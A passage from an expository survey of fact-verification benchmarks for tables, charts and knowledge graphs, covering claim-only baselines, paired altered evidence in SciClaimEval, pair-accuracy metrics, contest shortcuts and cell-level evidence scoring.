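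ChartFC took its claims from TabFact and, like TabFact, seems to be hard to label correctly from the claims alone. Akhtar and colleagues trained BERT on only the claims and got 52 percent accuracy, less than the 55.6 percent it could have scored by always answering "supported".

### Swapping names and using language models

Names in FactKG claims were replaced automatically, which leaves a claim's grammar and style intact. Negation is also a much weaker cue in FactKG than in FEVER, because many supported FactKG claims contain "not". Opsahl's reported precision and recall imply that about 54 percent of FactKG's negation claims are refuted, compared with 83 percent of the FEVER training claims that contain "did not".

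However, a swapped name may not fit the rest of the claim. One refuted claim is "AIDAstella was built by a company in New York." If the ship's name often appeared near German words in a model's training text, the model could reject the claim without having learned who built the ship. This kind of association falls somewhere between a wording cue and a remembered fact.

Language models can edit claims with smaller changes than hurried people make. Lu and colleagues sampled 100 refuted claims from SciFact, an earlier dataset of claims about scientific abstracts, and found that 85 merely added a negation. To avoid this fault in SciTab, they had InstructGPT change the claims as little as possible. In a sample of 60 refuted claims from SciTab, wrong calculations were the most common reason for refutation, accounting for 42 percent.

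SciTab's undecidable claims are at greater risk of being labelled correctly without the table. InstructGPT wrote them freely after seeing the table, whereas scientists wrote the supported claims, so a classifier might tell the two apart by style. In a sample of undecidable claims, about 12 percent refer to another table and 8 percent contain a vague "it" or "this", which a reader can notice from the claim alone. Lu and colleagues do not report a claim-only score in the main part of their paper, but they limited the risk by setting aside only 25 claims for training, too few for a model to learn many cues.

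A language model can also produce claims that nobody needs evidence to reject, such as the temperature in hours from ClimateViz.

Ho and colleagues point out in *SciClaimEval* that only the refuted claims in the science datasets SciTab and MuSciClaims are edited, so any trace of editing suggests "refuted". A model trained on the paper a claim comes from might also match the claim to the original sentence, and so get the label right without using the table or figure.

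SciClaimEval largely avoids these problems by altering the evidence instead of the claim. Nearly every claim appears once with each label, so a system can't infer the right label from the claim's wording. Ho and colleagues don't report a claim-only score, but this design makes one mostly unnecessary.

### Claim-only scores compared

The next table compares the available scores for models tested without the evidence with scores for the same or a closely related model given the evidence. "Baseline" is the score for always choosing the most common label.

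| Dataset | Model | Baseline | Claim only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | RoBERTa | 33.3 | 61.5 | 88.9 |
| FEVER, two labels | RoBERTa | about 50 | 79.1 | 92.2 |
| InfoTabS, α1 | BERT | 33.3 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| InfoTabS, α1 | RoBERTa-large | 33.3 | 60.5 | 75.1 |
| FactKG | BERT | 51.4 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| TabFact | BERT | about 50 | 50.5 | 65.1 |
| ChartFC | BERT | 55.6 | 52 | 63.8 |
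| ClaimDB | GPT-5-mini, without training on it | 33.3 | 36.7 | 82.7 |

Comparing raw claim-only scores across benchmarks can mislead if their baselines differ. The claim-only score is higher on FactKG (69.0 percent) than on InfoTabS (63.5 percent), but the FactKG score is 18 points above its baseline and the InfoTabS score is 30 points above its own.

### Wording or memory on FactKG?

Kim and colleagues expected claim-only models to benefit from both memorised facts and patterns in the claims. To look for the effect of memorisation, they trained BERT and BlueBERT on FactKG without the graph. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, from which DBpedia is extracted, while BlueBERT was pretrained on biomedical texts and, according to Kim and colleagues, not on Wikipedia. They also tested Flan-T5, a general language model, without training it on FactKG. The table also includes Opsahl's later claim-only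 BERT, which scored higher than the original, probably because of better training settings, and Kim and colleagues' GEAR system, which used the graph.

| Model | One-hop | Conjunction | Existence | Multi-hop | Negation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueBERT, claim only | 60.0 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| Flan-T5, claim only | 62.2 | 69.7 | 55.3 | 60.7 | 55.0 | 62.7 |
| BERT, claim only | 69.6 | 63.3 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
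| BERT, claim only (Opsahl) | 67.7 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 64.2 | 69.0 |
| GEAR, with the graph | 83.2 | 77.7 | 81.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 77.7 |

On multi-hop claims, BERT without the graph scored 70.06 percent and GEAR with the graph scored 68.84. The small difference could be chance, but the evidence GEAR retrieved did not help overall on these claims, probably because GEAR often followed the wrong path. Opsahl's best system used the graph successfully, but it beat claim-only BERT by only seven points on multi-hop claims, compared with 30 points on one-hop claims.

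BERT beat BlueBERT by 5.3 points overall. Kim and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from Wikipedia, which is plausible. But BlueBERT may also have been worse at picking up cues in the wording, because its training on medical abstracts prepared it poorly for conversational sentences about footballers and airports.

BERT led by 9.6 points on one-hop claims, which state a single fact and name everything involved, and by 12.3 points on multi-hop claims, which need two facts and leave out a name. If BERT were recalling individual facts, its lead should be largest on one-hop claims. General knowledge of which names belong together would explain this pattern better than recall of specific facts, such as who built a particular ship.

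BlueBERT's score also cannot be attributed to wording alone. Specialised models often start from the trained weights of a general one, and if BlueBERT did, it would have inherited some of BERT's knowledge of Wikipedia. The comparison would then understate the effect of memory. BlueBERT also scored only slightly above the baseline on some claim types. Opsahl's figures imply that about 58 percent of conjunctions are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would score within about two points of BlueBERT on those claims.

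Flan-T5's result is better evidence that knowledge matters. The model could not have learned FactKG's particular cues, yet it scored 11 points above the baseline overall and about 12 points above on conjunctions.

Wording also seems to matter. On conversational claims, claim-only BERT scored 68.1 percent after training on other conversational claims, but 63.9 percent after training on formally written ones. A remembered fact should be equally useful in either style. However, the conversational training set was about twice as large, which may account for some of the difference. A cleaner test would replace the names with invented ones, which would remove the facts but keep the phrasing.

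### Newer models without the evidence

Large language models store far more facts than BERT, so answering from memory should now be a more effective shortcut. In May 2024, Opsahl gave GPT-4o 100 FactKG claims and told it to use only what it had learned in training. It scored between 73 and 76 percent, depending on how many claims it received at once. GPT-4o had seen no more than a few examples from FactKG, yet it did at least as well as BERT had after training on tens of thousands. With only 100 claims, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

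GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it was using facts learned in training. When a claim said that Eamonn Butler had studied at the University of Texas, it answered that Butler was a British author and economist who had not studied there. It rejected a claim that the band Clinton Gregory had made a rock album on the grounds that Gregory was a country musician.

Few researchers have published tests of 2025 or 2026 models without the evidence. ClaimDB is one exception. GPT-5-mini scored 36.7 percent without the database, which suggests that it was not answering from memory. But the score doesn't rule out cues in the wording of the claims. A model with no database might answer "not enough information" to nearly everything, which would score about 33.3 percent even if the wording gave away the correct labels. Training a classifier on the claims alone would be a better way to find such cues.

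In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge 500 claims from *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of real-world claims checked against text, without giving it any documents. The model answered "not enough evidence" for 47 percent of the claims, called 133 refuted and 99 supported, and labelled the rest as having conflicting evidence. With documents, the full system answered "not enough evidence" for only 2.4 percent.

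Bakke and Heggelund compared Llama's answers from memory with the full system's answers, but did not measure how many of the memory-based answers were correct. The full system rejected 81 percent of the claims that Llama had rejected from memory, only somewhat more than the 67 percent it rejected overall. Of the 99 claims that Llama called supported, the full system accepted only about 38. Memory was evidently a weak guide to what the documents would show, at least for this small model.

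It is unclear how much memory contributes to the highest scores on TabFact. GPT-5-mini scores about 95 percent with the table and a plain prompt, but it was almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, where the tables come from. The score of 50.5 percent without a table comes from a 2019 model, so it doesn't show how much a 2025 model could get right from memory.

### What a claim-only score can't establish

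A high claim-only score shows that a model can often predict the label from the claim's wording, but a model that also has the evidence may not be doing so. When RoBERTa-large had the InfoTabS infoboxes, it may still have relied on wording for most of its correct answers, or it may have learned to read the infobox even when the wording would have been enough. Its scores are compatible with either explanation.

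Changing the training data can give better evidence of whether a model relies on cues in a claim's wording. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to FEVER training claims that went against the usual pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". This reduced the share of the weight for "did not" that fell on refuted claims from 83 to 35 percent. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims then fell from 80.8 to 76.0 percent for ESIM, a neural network that reads both the claim and the evidence, and from 86.2 to 84.6 percent for BERT. Some of the original accuracy therefore probably came from cues even though the evidence was available, but reweighting can also make training less effective in other ways.

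*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which tests models on InfoTabS, also uses another approach, editing the claim while keeping the evidence the same. Some edits should change the label and others should not. In the earlier table of ferries, the Birch carries 340 passengers, so "The Birch carries more than 300 passengers" is supported. Lowering 300 to 250 must leave the claim supported. Raising the number to 320 also leaves the claim supported, but raising it to 400 makes the claim refuted, so a person has to check each increase against the table. A model that relies on wording is likely to give the same answer to all four versions.

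A claim-only score near chance suggests that the wording of the claims does not give away the labels, but it does not prove that a system reasons. The claim-only model may just have failed to learn. Table-BERT did no better than guessing when it received TabFact's tables as plain lists of cells, even though the tables contained the answers. A claim-only model could miss a real cue in the same way, especially in a small dataset.

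A claim-only test can't detect shortcuts that rely on the evidence. For example, systems on SEM-TAB-FACTS treated words shared with the table as a sign of support, and the Latent Program Algorithm ran spurious programs on TabFact.

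## What happens when the evidence is altered and the claim stays the same?

SciClaimEval shows the same claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, so the claim's wording gives no clue to the label. The earlier table of ferries supports the claim "The Birch carries the most passengers", because the Birch has room for 340 people and the other boats have room for fewer. Swapping the Birch's number with the Cedar's makes the table refute the claim. A system that ignores the table, even one that memorized the true numbers in training, gives the claim the same label both times and gets exactly one right.

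*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced VitaminC, a large dataset of this kind for text. Much of its evidence comes from more than 100,000 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, each paired with opposite claims. Suppose an edit changes the Cedar's capacity from 310 to 360 after its refit. The old sentence supports "The Cedar holds fewer than 350 people" and refutes "The Cedar holds more than 350 people", and the new sentence does the reverse.

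Because these edits were real, both versions read like ordinary Wikipedia text. Tables and charts rarely come with a revision history, so researchers usually have to alter them themselves.

### Altered infoboxes

In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?*, a team led by Vivek Gupta, who had also led the work on InfoTabS, altered the InfoTabS infoboxes and tested RoBERTa-large. The model scored about 75 percent on the easiest InfoTabS test set.

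In the first experiment, the researchers deleted the rows that crowd workers had marked as relevant to each claim. One claim is that *Breakfast in America*, a Supertramp record, is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes. Without the rows for genre and length, the infobox can't confirm or refute the claim, so the label should change to neutral. But 76 percent of the model's "supported" verdicts and 79 percent of its "refuted" verdicts failed to change to neutral, and most kept their original label.

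In the second experiment, the researchers changed the contents of the rows. Some changes left the label unchanged. For example, they gave *Breakfast in America* the 125-minute running time of the film *Bridesmaids*, along with the film's claim about running time. Other changes reversed the label. The infobox lists the album's release date as March 1979, which refutes the claim that it came out at the end of the year. Changing "March" to "December" makes the infobox support the claim. Three annotators made 942 such reversals by hand for the easiest test set. The next table leaves out neutral claims.

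| Model | Original infobox | Altered, same label | Altered, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 72.0 | 69.7 | 44.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, claim only | 60.9 | 58.2 | 27.7 |

The model lost only two points when the facts changed but the label stayed the same, and 28 points when both changed. Some of the 28-point loss comes from mistakes in the new labels, since annotators checking one another's work found only 87 percent of them correct. The rest suggests that the model often gave the same answer it would have given for the original infobox.

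A model that is right about the original infobox and wrong about the altered one may have relied on the claim's wording or remembered the real fact from Wikipedia. This pattern appeared for 33 percent of claims where a model given only the claim was also right about the original, so wording can explain those failures. It appeared for another 12 percent where the claim-only model was wrong, and the researchers attribute those failures to memory. The evidence for memory is weaker than it looks, because in a further 11 percent of cases the claim-only model was wrong and the full model failed on the original infobox but succeeded on the altered one. Many of the failures in the 12 and 11 percent groups may therefore be ordinary misreadings.

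Training on 300 extra examples with altered infoboxes raised accuracy on the reversed labels from 44 to 52 percent but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 75 to 67 percent. The researchers conclude that the original score had depended heavily on patterns specific to the dataset.

RoBERTa-large is an old model, but newer ones can fail in a similar way. *Chartographer* (2026) redraws charts with different data and asks the same question. Models that answered correctly for the original chart sometimes failed on the new one, in some cases by giving the old answer. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses pairs of original and altered tables to test whether language models answer from the table or from memorised facts. Both use questions instead of claims.

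### How SciClaimEval alters tables and figures

SciClaimEval applies the same idea to scientific papers. Ho and colleagues collected 180 papers on machine learning, language processing and medicine, and searched them for sentences near a mention of a table or figure. Eleven graduate students and researchers then judged whether the evidence supported each sentence. They set aside claims that relied on subjective terms such as "large margin", which had caused many problems in SciTab.

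For each remaining supported claim, an annotator altered the table or figure until it no longer supported the claim. In tables, annotators could change the numbers in cells, swap the names of two rows or columns, or add or remove a row or column. In figures, they could flip a graph, swap legend or axis labels, or replace a graph with another from the same paper. They also moved or invented data points and changed the heights of bars.

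Ho and colleagues present one claim with two versions of its figure, one that supports it and one that doesn't. The claim is that a measure called TTQ "decreases continuously" on all three datasets as more unrelated words enter a set of topics. Because the claim covers every step on every dataset, a small edit that adds a single rise anywhere is enough to refute it.

The first release has 1,664 samples, each pairing a claim with one version of its evidence. Of these, 1,005 use tables and 659 use figures. The evidence supports the claim in 876 samples and refutes it in 788. The numbers differ because the annotators could not find a sensible way to alter the evidence for 88 claims, most of them about figures.

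To measure human performance, two people judged 45 samples with tables and another two judged 35 with figures. Their average macro-F1 was 87.9 for tables and 89.6 for figures. With so few samples, either score could be off by nine or ten points.

### Why pair accuracy is stricter

Pair accuracy requires the right label for both copies of a claim. Suppose that a system is right with probability a on supported copies and b on refuted ones, and that a mistake on one copy makes a mistake on the other neither more nor less likely. Then

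pair accuracy = a × b,

or a² if the system does equally well on both. The next table compares this with ordinary accuracy for several imaginary systems.

| What the system does | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence and gives both copies the same label | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each copy | 50 | 25 |
| Tosses one coin per pair and gives the copies opposite labels | 50 | 50 |
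| Is right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes | 80 | 64 |
| Is right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes | 90 | 81 |

The first three systems have the same ordinary accuracy, although only the first is completely insensitive to the change in the evidence. The third system has no information about the evidence either, but it uses the fact that the two copies have opposite labels, which doubles its pair accuracy from 25 to 50 percent.

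The results for the altered infoboxes also allow a rough estimate of pair accuracy. RoBERTa-large got 72 percent of the claims right with the original infobox and 44 percent right after the infobox was altered to reverse the correct label. If its mistakes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right for about 32 percent of claims (0.72 × 0.44). The published breakdown of its errors implies that it got both right for only about 27 percent. The figure is lower because the model tended to repeat its first answer.

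Nobody has published a human pair accuracy for SciClaimEval. People scored 87.9 on tables and 89.6 on figures, so if their mistakes were unrelated, they would get both items in a pair right about 77 percent of the time for tables and 80 percent for figures. A pair accuracy in the seventies is therefore close to what a careful person might get.

### Judging each copy on its own

Ho and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, and Bao and colleagues (the SciTrue team) later added newer ones. The table shows results on the 352 pairs in the validation set. The last column is the macro-F1 squared, which is roughly the pair accuracy to expect if a model's mistakes on the two copies are unrelated.

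| Model | Macro-F1 | Pair accuracy | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.3 | 74.4 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.5 | 69.9 | 71 |
| o4-mini | 82.9 | 68.2 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 67.6 | 69 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 76.0 | 54.8 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.1 | 46.9 | 52 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 67.8 | 40.1 | 46 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 48.6 | 10.8 | 24 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 1.7 | 23 |

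Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model labels the claim correctly for both the original and the altered evidence. The strongest models score about as well as they would if their mistakes on the two versions were unrelated. The weakest score far lower than that, which means they usually gave both versions the same label. LLaVA-Mistral-7B barely responded to the edits. Its macro-F1 of 47.9 is close to what random guessing would produce, but its pair accuracy was 1.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

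Bao and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 as better than o4-mini, but the two models are level on this task in their corrected scores. Opus 4.8 was clearly ahead only when it saw both versions of the evidence and had to choose between them. The SciTrue team also gave most of its models both the text and the image of each table, but gave o4-mini only the image, so the newer models had some help.

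The gap between tables and figures has almost closed for the newest models. These scores are plain accuracy on the validation set.

| Model | Tables | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 79.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 76.3 | 61.9 |

Claude Fable 5 scores about the same as people on tables and four points lower on figures, which is well within the margin of error of the human score. Ho and colleagues had found that people did substantially better than models on figures, but the best model they tested was o4-mini.

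Some edits are harder to catch than others, as the next table shows. It combines o4-mini's results on the validation and test sets and omits a few unusual table edits.

| Edit | Pairs | o4-mini's pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Change numbers in cells | 309 | 71 |
| Swap row or column names | 164 | 67 |
| Add or remove rows or columns | 14 | 50 |
| Flip a graph | 40 | 63 |
| Swap legend labels | 103 | 61 |
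| Swap category labels | 36 | 50 |
| Exchange graphs | 19 | 47 |
| Other changes to figures | 98 | 51 |

o4-mini did better on swapped legend labels than on exchanged graphs, even though swapping two labels changes much less of the image. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the order of the results, but the comparison is rough because only 19 graphs were exchanged.

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) also used SciClaimEval, but kept the evidence the same and had language models rewrite the claims in different styles. Accuracy stayed largely the same for most models, although their confidence shifted more noticeably. This is reassuring about changes in style, but the rewrites were not designed to fool the models.

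### Matching the two copies

Fourteen teams entered a 2026 contest on SciClaimEval at NTCIR-19, a series of evaluations run from Japan. The organisers hid the field that links the two copies of each claim but left the claims unchanged. Bao and colleagues recovered all 352 pairs in the validation set by grouping samples with identical claims.

Their system then worked as follows:

1. Several models look at each sample separately and give it a support score between 0 and 1.
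2. The system combines the scores from the different models.
3. It finds the two samples with the same claim and compares their combined scores.
4. It labels the sample with the higher score "supported" and the other "refuted". A claim that appears only once is "supported".

Suppose the original table gets a score of 0.9 and the altered one 0.7. A system that judges each sample on its own, with a threshold of 0.5, labels both "supported" and gets the pair wrong. Once the two samples are matched, the system only has to score the altered table lower than the original to get both labels right.

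Three models together had a pair accuracy of 72.2 percent, or 73.0 percent when the system used different models for tables and figures. Matching raised this to 93.5 percent, and adding GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 96.2 percent. On the official test, SciTrue reached 98.1 percent from images and 98.4 percent when it also had the tables as text.

Random choice would have produced much of the improvement. Before matching, the three models labeled both copies correctly in 253 of the 352 pairs and gave both copies the same label in 96. Choosing at random which copy to relabel in each of those 96 pairs would fix about 48 of them and raise pair accuracy from 72 to about 86 percent. The support scores picked the right copy in 80 of the 96. The models' scores therefore usually differed in the right direction between the two versions, even when the difference was too small to change the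 verdict.

Matching turns two judgements into one choice. A system that judges the copies separately has a 25 percent chance of getting a pair right by guessing, while a system that knows the labels are opposite has a 50 percent chance. One way to allow for this is to measure how far a score gets from chance to perfection:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance).

Claude Fable 5 scored 74.4 percent without matching and 95.7 percent with it. A guess is more likely to be right with matching, but the improvement is still large after correcting for this, with scores 66 percent and 91 percent of the way from chance to perfect. This is because comparing two versions is also an easier task. Ho and colleagues note that people find it easier too, since they can look for the differences first and then ask which of them matter to the claim.

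The official results show how much matching distorted the ranking. All of these systems worked from images.

| Team | Compared the copies? | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTrue | Yes | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Bonn-Juelich Informatics | Yes | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| University of Southampton | Yes | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Denso IT Laboratory | Yes | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| TakasuLab | No | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| VerifyAI | No | 85.3 | 72.2 |

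Denso IT Laboratory finished above TakasuLab although its accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower. A system that always gives the two copies in a pair opposite labels gets both right or both wrong, so its pair accuracy is about the same as its accuracy. TakasuLab's mistakes were spread over more pairs, and one mistake is enough to make a pair count as wrong. Its pair accuracy of 73.8 percent is close to the 75 percent expected if its mistakes were unrelated, which is the square of its accuracy.

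TakasuLab's system, which used Python code to check conditions in the claims, was the best of those that treated each sample separately. *SciLens* (2026) also treats samples separately. This setting is the one that matters to a reviewer, who has one claim, one table and no second version to compare. Without the matching, Bonn-Juelich's pair accuracy on the validation set fell from 94.3 to 82.7 percent. That is higher than Claude Fable 5's 74.4 percent, but Bonn-Juelich's system also included some human review.

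The rules didn't forbid matching, and Bao and colleagues were open about using it. Ho and colleagues call it a clear shortcoming of their design and plan to remove the information from future contests. They could do this by giving each system only one copy of each claim, but they would then need two groups of runs to calculate pair accuracy.

### Clues in the files and the images

Other clues can reveal a claim's label even when its wording does not. For example, claims without a refuted copy appear only once, and every claim that appears only once is supported. A system can therefore label these claims correctly just by counting how often each one appears.

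The order of the rows can also give away the answer. Bao and colleagues noticed that the validation file always lists the supported copy of a claim directly before the refuted one. A program that breaks ties in favour of the first row therefore gains points from the order alone. With this rule, their matching system scored 94.9 percent instead of 93.5 percent.

The order mattered more when a model saw both versions at once. Bao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two images in pairs that were difficult for the other models, and the full system seemed to reach 96.9 percent. But the file had put the supporting image first, and Opus 4.8 favored the first image. It chose correctly 97 percent of the time in that order, but 82 percent of the time when the images were reversed.

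Other models also tend to pick the first image. Ho and colleagues found this in almost every run in the part of the contest where systems had to choose between two versions, and they don't know why. A fairer method is to show each pair twice, once in each order, and accept an answer only if the system picks the same image both times.

Leaks like this are easy to miss. The SciTrue team's software initially reported a pair accuracy of 99.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 on its own. The team found that the software had used the hidden link between copies and filled in a default answer whenever the model failed to respond. The corrected score was 74.4 percent.

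The altered images may also contain clues. In machine learning papers, the best result in each column is often in bold, so an annotator who changes a number may leave the wrong one in bold. Totals may no longer add up, and a new label may differ slightly in size from the others. A model that learned to spot these traces could label a claim refuted without reading it. Training a model on the images alone would test for this, just as a claim-only baseline tests for clues in the wording.

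### Wrong labels

An altered table doesn't always refute the claim. Bao and colleagues found one such case among the pairs their system got wrong, where the only edit made a p-value more significant. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and a more significant one strengthens the case for an effect. The direction of the effect hadn't changed, so the claim still held, but the altered table's label in the dataset was "refuted".

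They reported the three clearest cases to the organisers, who confirmed the problem. After this and other feedback, Ho and colleagues released a cleaned version with 1,633 samples, 31 fewer than before. The validation scores above come from the original version.

Matching can hide errors of this kind. A system that judges the copies separately would correctly call both "supported" and lose credit for the pair. A system that matches them has to call one "refuted", even though neither is, and it gets full credit if it happens to pick the altered one. The near-perfect scores in the contest are therefore weak evidence that the remaining labels are correct.

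### Can a reader detect a swapped legend?

Bao and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors can't be fixed from the image alone. Swapping two labels in a legend leaves the chart internally consistent, so the edit can't be detected from the image. In one of their examples, a radar chart, orange stands for one dataset in the original and another in the altered copy. The annotator also swapped two axis labels but didn't move any of the points. All three models gave the same verdict for both versions.

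The argument confuses checking a claim against a chart with detecting whether the chart was edited. A system only has to check whether the chart, as it stands, supports the claim. The earlier ferry chart shows that the Birch carried 62,000 passengers in summer and 30,000 in winter. If somebody swaps the two labels in the legend, the chart shows the reverse. Anyone can then see that the chart refutes the claim that the Birch carried more than twice as many passengers in summer as in winter, even without seeing the original or suspecting an edit.

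If swapping the chart's labels makes no difference to the claim, the chart still supports it and the "refuted" label is wrong. Whether or not the swap matters, the answer depends on what the chart shows. Bao and colleagues accept that the swap is a valid refutation and that a relabelled curve represents the new method in that image, which is all a system needs to reach the right verdict.

Their scores are also evidence against their conclusion. If swapped legends were undetectable, a system choosing between the two copies would be right about half the time. Their system was right for 89 percent of swapped legends and 80 percent of swapped category labels. It scored 97 percent on changed numbers in tables, so the swaps are harder to detect, but far from impossible. The test set originally had 53 pairs with one of the two kinds of swap. Guessing would get about 26 of these wrong, while SciTrue's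 best run from images made about eight errors in the entire test.

Bao and colleagues based their conclusion on about 28 failures from an earlier version of the system and did not repeat the count. By the time they had added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, better models had fixed many of the errors, and only about 13 pairs were still wrong.

More likely, the models didn't trace the colours accurately enough. In another failure, the edit swapped two method names in the legend and changed only 0.3 percent of the image. A model that relies on the chart's general shape, or on an assumption that the newer method does better, could easily give both versions the same label.

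Bao and colleagues gave their models passages from the source paper for claims that needed context, and pair accuracy fell from 92.2 to 84.3 percent. The source paper describes the original figure, so it supports the claim whichever version the model is given.

They then used the same passages to ask Claude Opus 4.8 whether the image was consistent with the paper. This caught some alterations, such as a table that gave 80.52 percent where the paper gave 85.52. But it raised the matching system's score only from 93.5 to 93.6 percent, partly because it could find a suitable passage for only about half of the pairs. Such a check could be useful to a journal editor looking for errors or fraud. However, SciClaimEval tests whether the evidence supports the claim, and a chart can disagree with its paper and still support the claim.

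## Does a correct verdict rest on the right part of the evidence?

A system can respond to changes in a table and still read the wrong part of it. The earlier table of ferries supports the claim "The Cedar carries more passengers than the Alder", because the Cedar has room for 310 people and the Alder for 220. A system that reads the wrong column compares the years 2015 and 1998 instead. The Cedar's number is still larger, so the system also answers "supported". Like a spurious program on TabFact, it reaches the correct label by luck, and a benchmark that scores only the label counts its answer as correct.

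Some benchmarks therefore require the system to identify its evidence. The FEVEROUS score includes this requirement but does not penalise irrelevant cells. Precision and recall over cells penalise both irrelevant and missing ones.

### Precision and recall over cells

Let G be the cells a person needs to judge the claim, and S the cells the system selects. Then

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S| and recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|,

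where |S ∩ G| is the number of cells in both sets. F1 combines the two as before. For the claim about the Cedar and the Alder, G contains the two capacities, 310 and 220. Apart from the boats' names and the headings, the table has nine cells.

| Cells selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 and 220 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 310 only | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| Both capacities and both years | 50 | 100 | 67 |
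| All nine cells | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| The years 2015 and 1998 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cells needed to check a claim aren't always obvious. *TraceBack* (2026) describes a system for finding evidence in tables that looks for the smallest sufficient set of cells, including those needed only for intermediate steps. The claim "The newest ferry carries the most passengers" mentions no year, but a reader needs the years to check it. The Birch's and Cedar's years and capacities show that neither boat is both the newest and the largest. Either the Alder's year or its capacity is enough to rule it out, so two sets of five cells are equally good.

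### Selecting cells in SEM-TAB-FACTS

For the second task in the SEM-TAB-FACTS contest, Wang and colleagues counted a cell as relevant if it belonged to a minimal set that would let a person judge the claim with all the other cells blurred out. Where there are several minimal sets, the dataset lists them all, and a system is scored against the one that gives it the highest score. The researchers marked the cells themselves after finding crowd workers' annotations too unreliable. In their trial on 102 claims, all three annotators agreed on both the label and the cells for 92.

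Only about 11 percent of the cells in the test set are relevant. Selecting cells at random gives an F1 of 20.5, and selecting every cell that shares a word with the claim gives 47.4. The winning team at selecting cells, BreakingBERT@IITK, scored 65.2. King001 had the best score for verdicts, 84.5, and scored 62.1 on cells. One team on the separate, unverified leaderboard reached 88.7.

One score counts cells and the other counts claims, so the 19-point gap isn't the share of correct verdicts that rested on the wrong cells. Some teams also used different methods for the two tasks, so the cells they submitted may have been unrelated to their verdicts.

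Evidence was harder to find for refuted claims. They made up 86 percent of the claims with cell scores below 30, while supported claims made up 74 percent of those above 70. A false claim often names a value that is not in the relevant cells, so matching words is less helpful for finding them. The training data may also have contributed. Only program-generated claims came with marked cells, and for some kinds of refuted claim, such as a wrong maximum, the program marked none.

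### Right labels with the wrong cells

Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced SciTabAlign in *Table-Text Alignment* and asked the same models for both a label and the table cells it was based on. To build the dataset, four of the researchers checked the labels of SciTab's 868 supported and refuted claims, kept 372 usable claims, and highlighted the smallest set of cells needed to verify each one.

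A second annotator then marked the cells for 137 claims. Their choices had a precision of 75.2, a recall of 89.1 and an average F1 of 78.0 when scored against the first annotator's. People evidently agree on most of the important cells but not on exactly how many to include, so a model could score well below 100 and still choose sensibly.

The next table shows results for models that reasoned step by step. "Good cells" means a cell F1 of at least 50, and the last four columns give percentages of all claims. GPT-4o's results cover only 100 claims because of the cost.

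| Model | Cell F1 | Right label, good cells | Right label, poor cells | Wrong label, good cells | Wrong label, poor cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 30.0 | 58.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.8 | 44.1 | 33.9 | 8.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 36.8 | 26.1 | 47.8 | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0 | 4.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.6 | 10.5 | 53.0 | 5.6 | 30.9 |

GPT-4o labeled 88 claims correctly but chose poor cells for 58 of them. It never selected exactly the same cells as the annotators. Only Qwen2.5-72B did, for 4.6 percent of claims.

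Whether a model chose good cells also did little to predict whether its label was correct. Llama 3.1-70B chose good cells for 35 percent of the claims it labelled correctly and 40 percent of those it got wrong. Only Qwen2.5-72B chose good cells clearly more often for the claims it labelled correctly, at 57 percent against 40. If the models had based their verdicts on the cells they listed, good cells and correct labels should have occurred together more often.

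Ho and colleagues take the results as a sign that the predictions do not come from faithful reasoning. That may be so, but a model might also read the right cell and then give the wrong row or column number for it. GPT-4o had no exact matches at all, so errors such as miscounting rows or including headings in the count are plausibly part of the explanation.

In *ViTaB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave small multimodal models a question, its correct answer and a table with labelled rows and columns, and asked which cells supported the answer. In a separate test, the models answered the questions themselves. With tables written as plain text, four models averaged 55 percent on the questions but only 26 percent on the cells. They found the right row far more often than the right column. With tables in JSON, a nested text format, they still answered 55 percent of the questions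 correctly but named the right cells less than 1 percent of the time. They must often have found the data they needed to answer, so a wrong citation is weak evidence that a model read the wrong cell.

Ho and colleagues also gave models only the cells that people had marked. With these cells instead of the full table, Llama 3.1-70B's macro-F1 on the labels rose from 75.2 to 80.1, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 83.5 to 80.6. The marked cells therefore usually contain enough to judge the claim, but the test doesn't show which cells the models use when they have the whole table.

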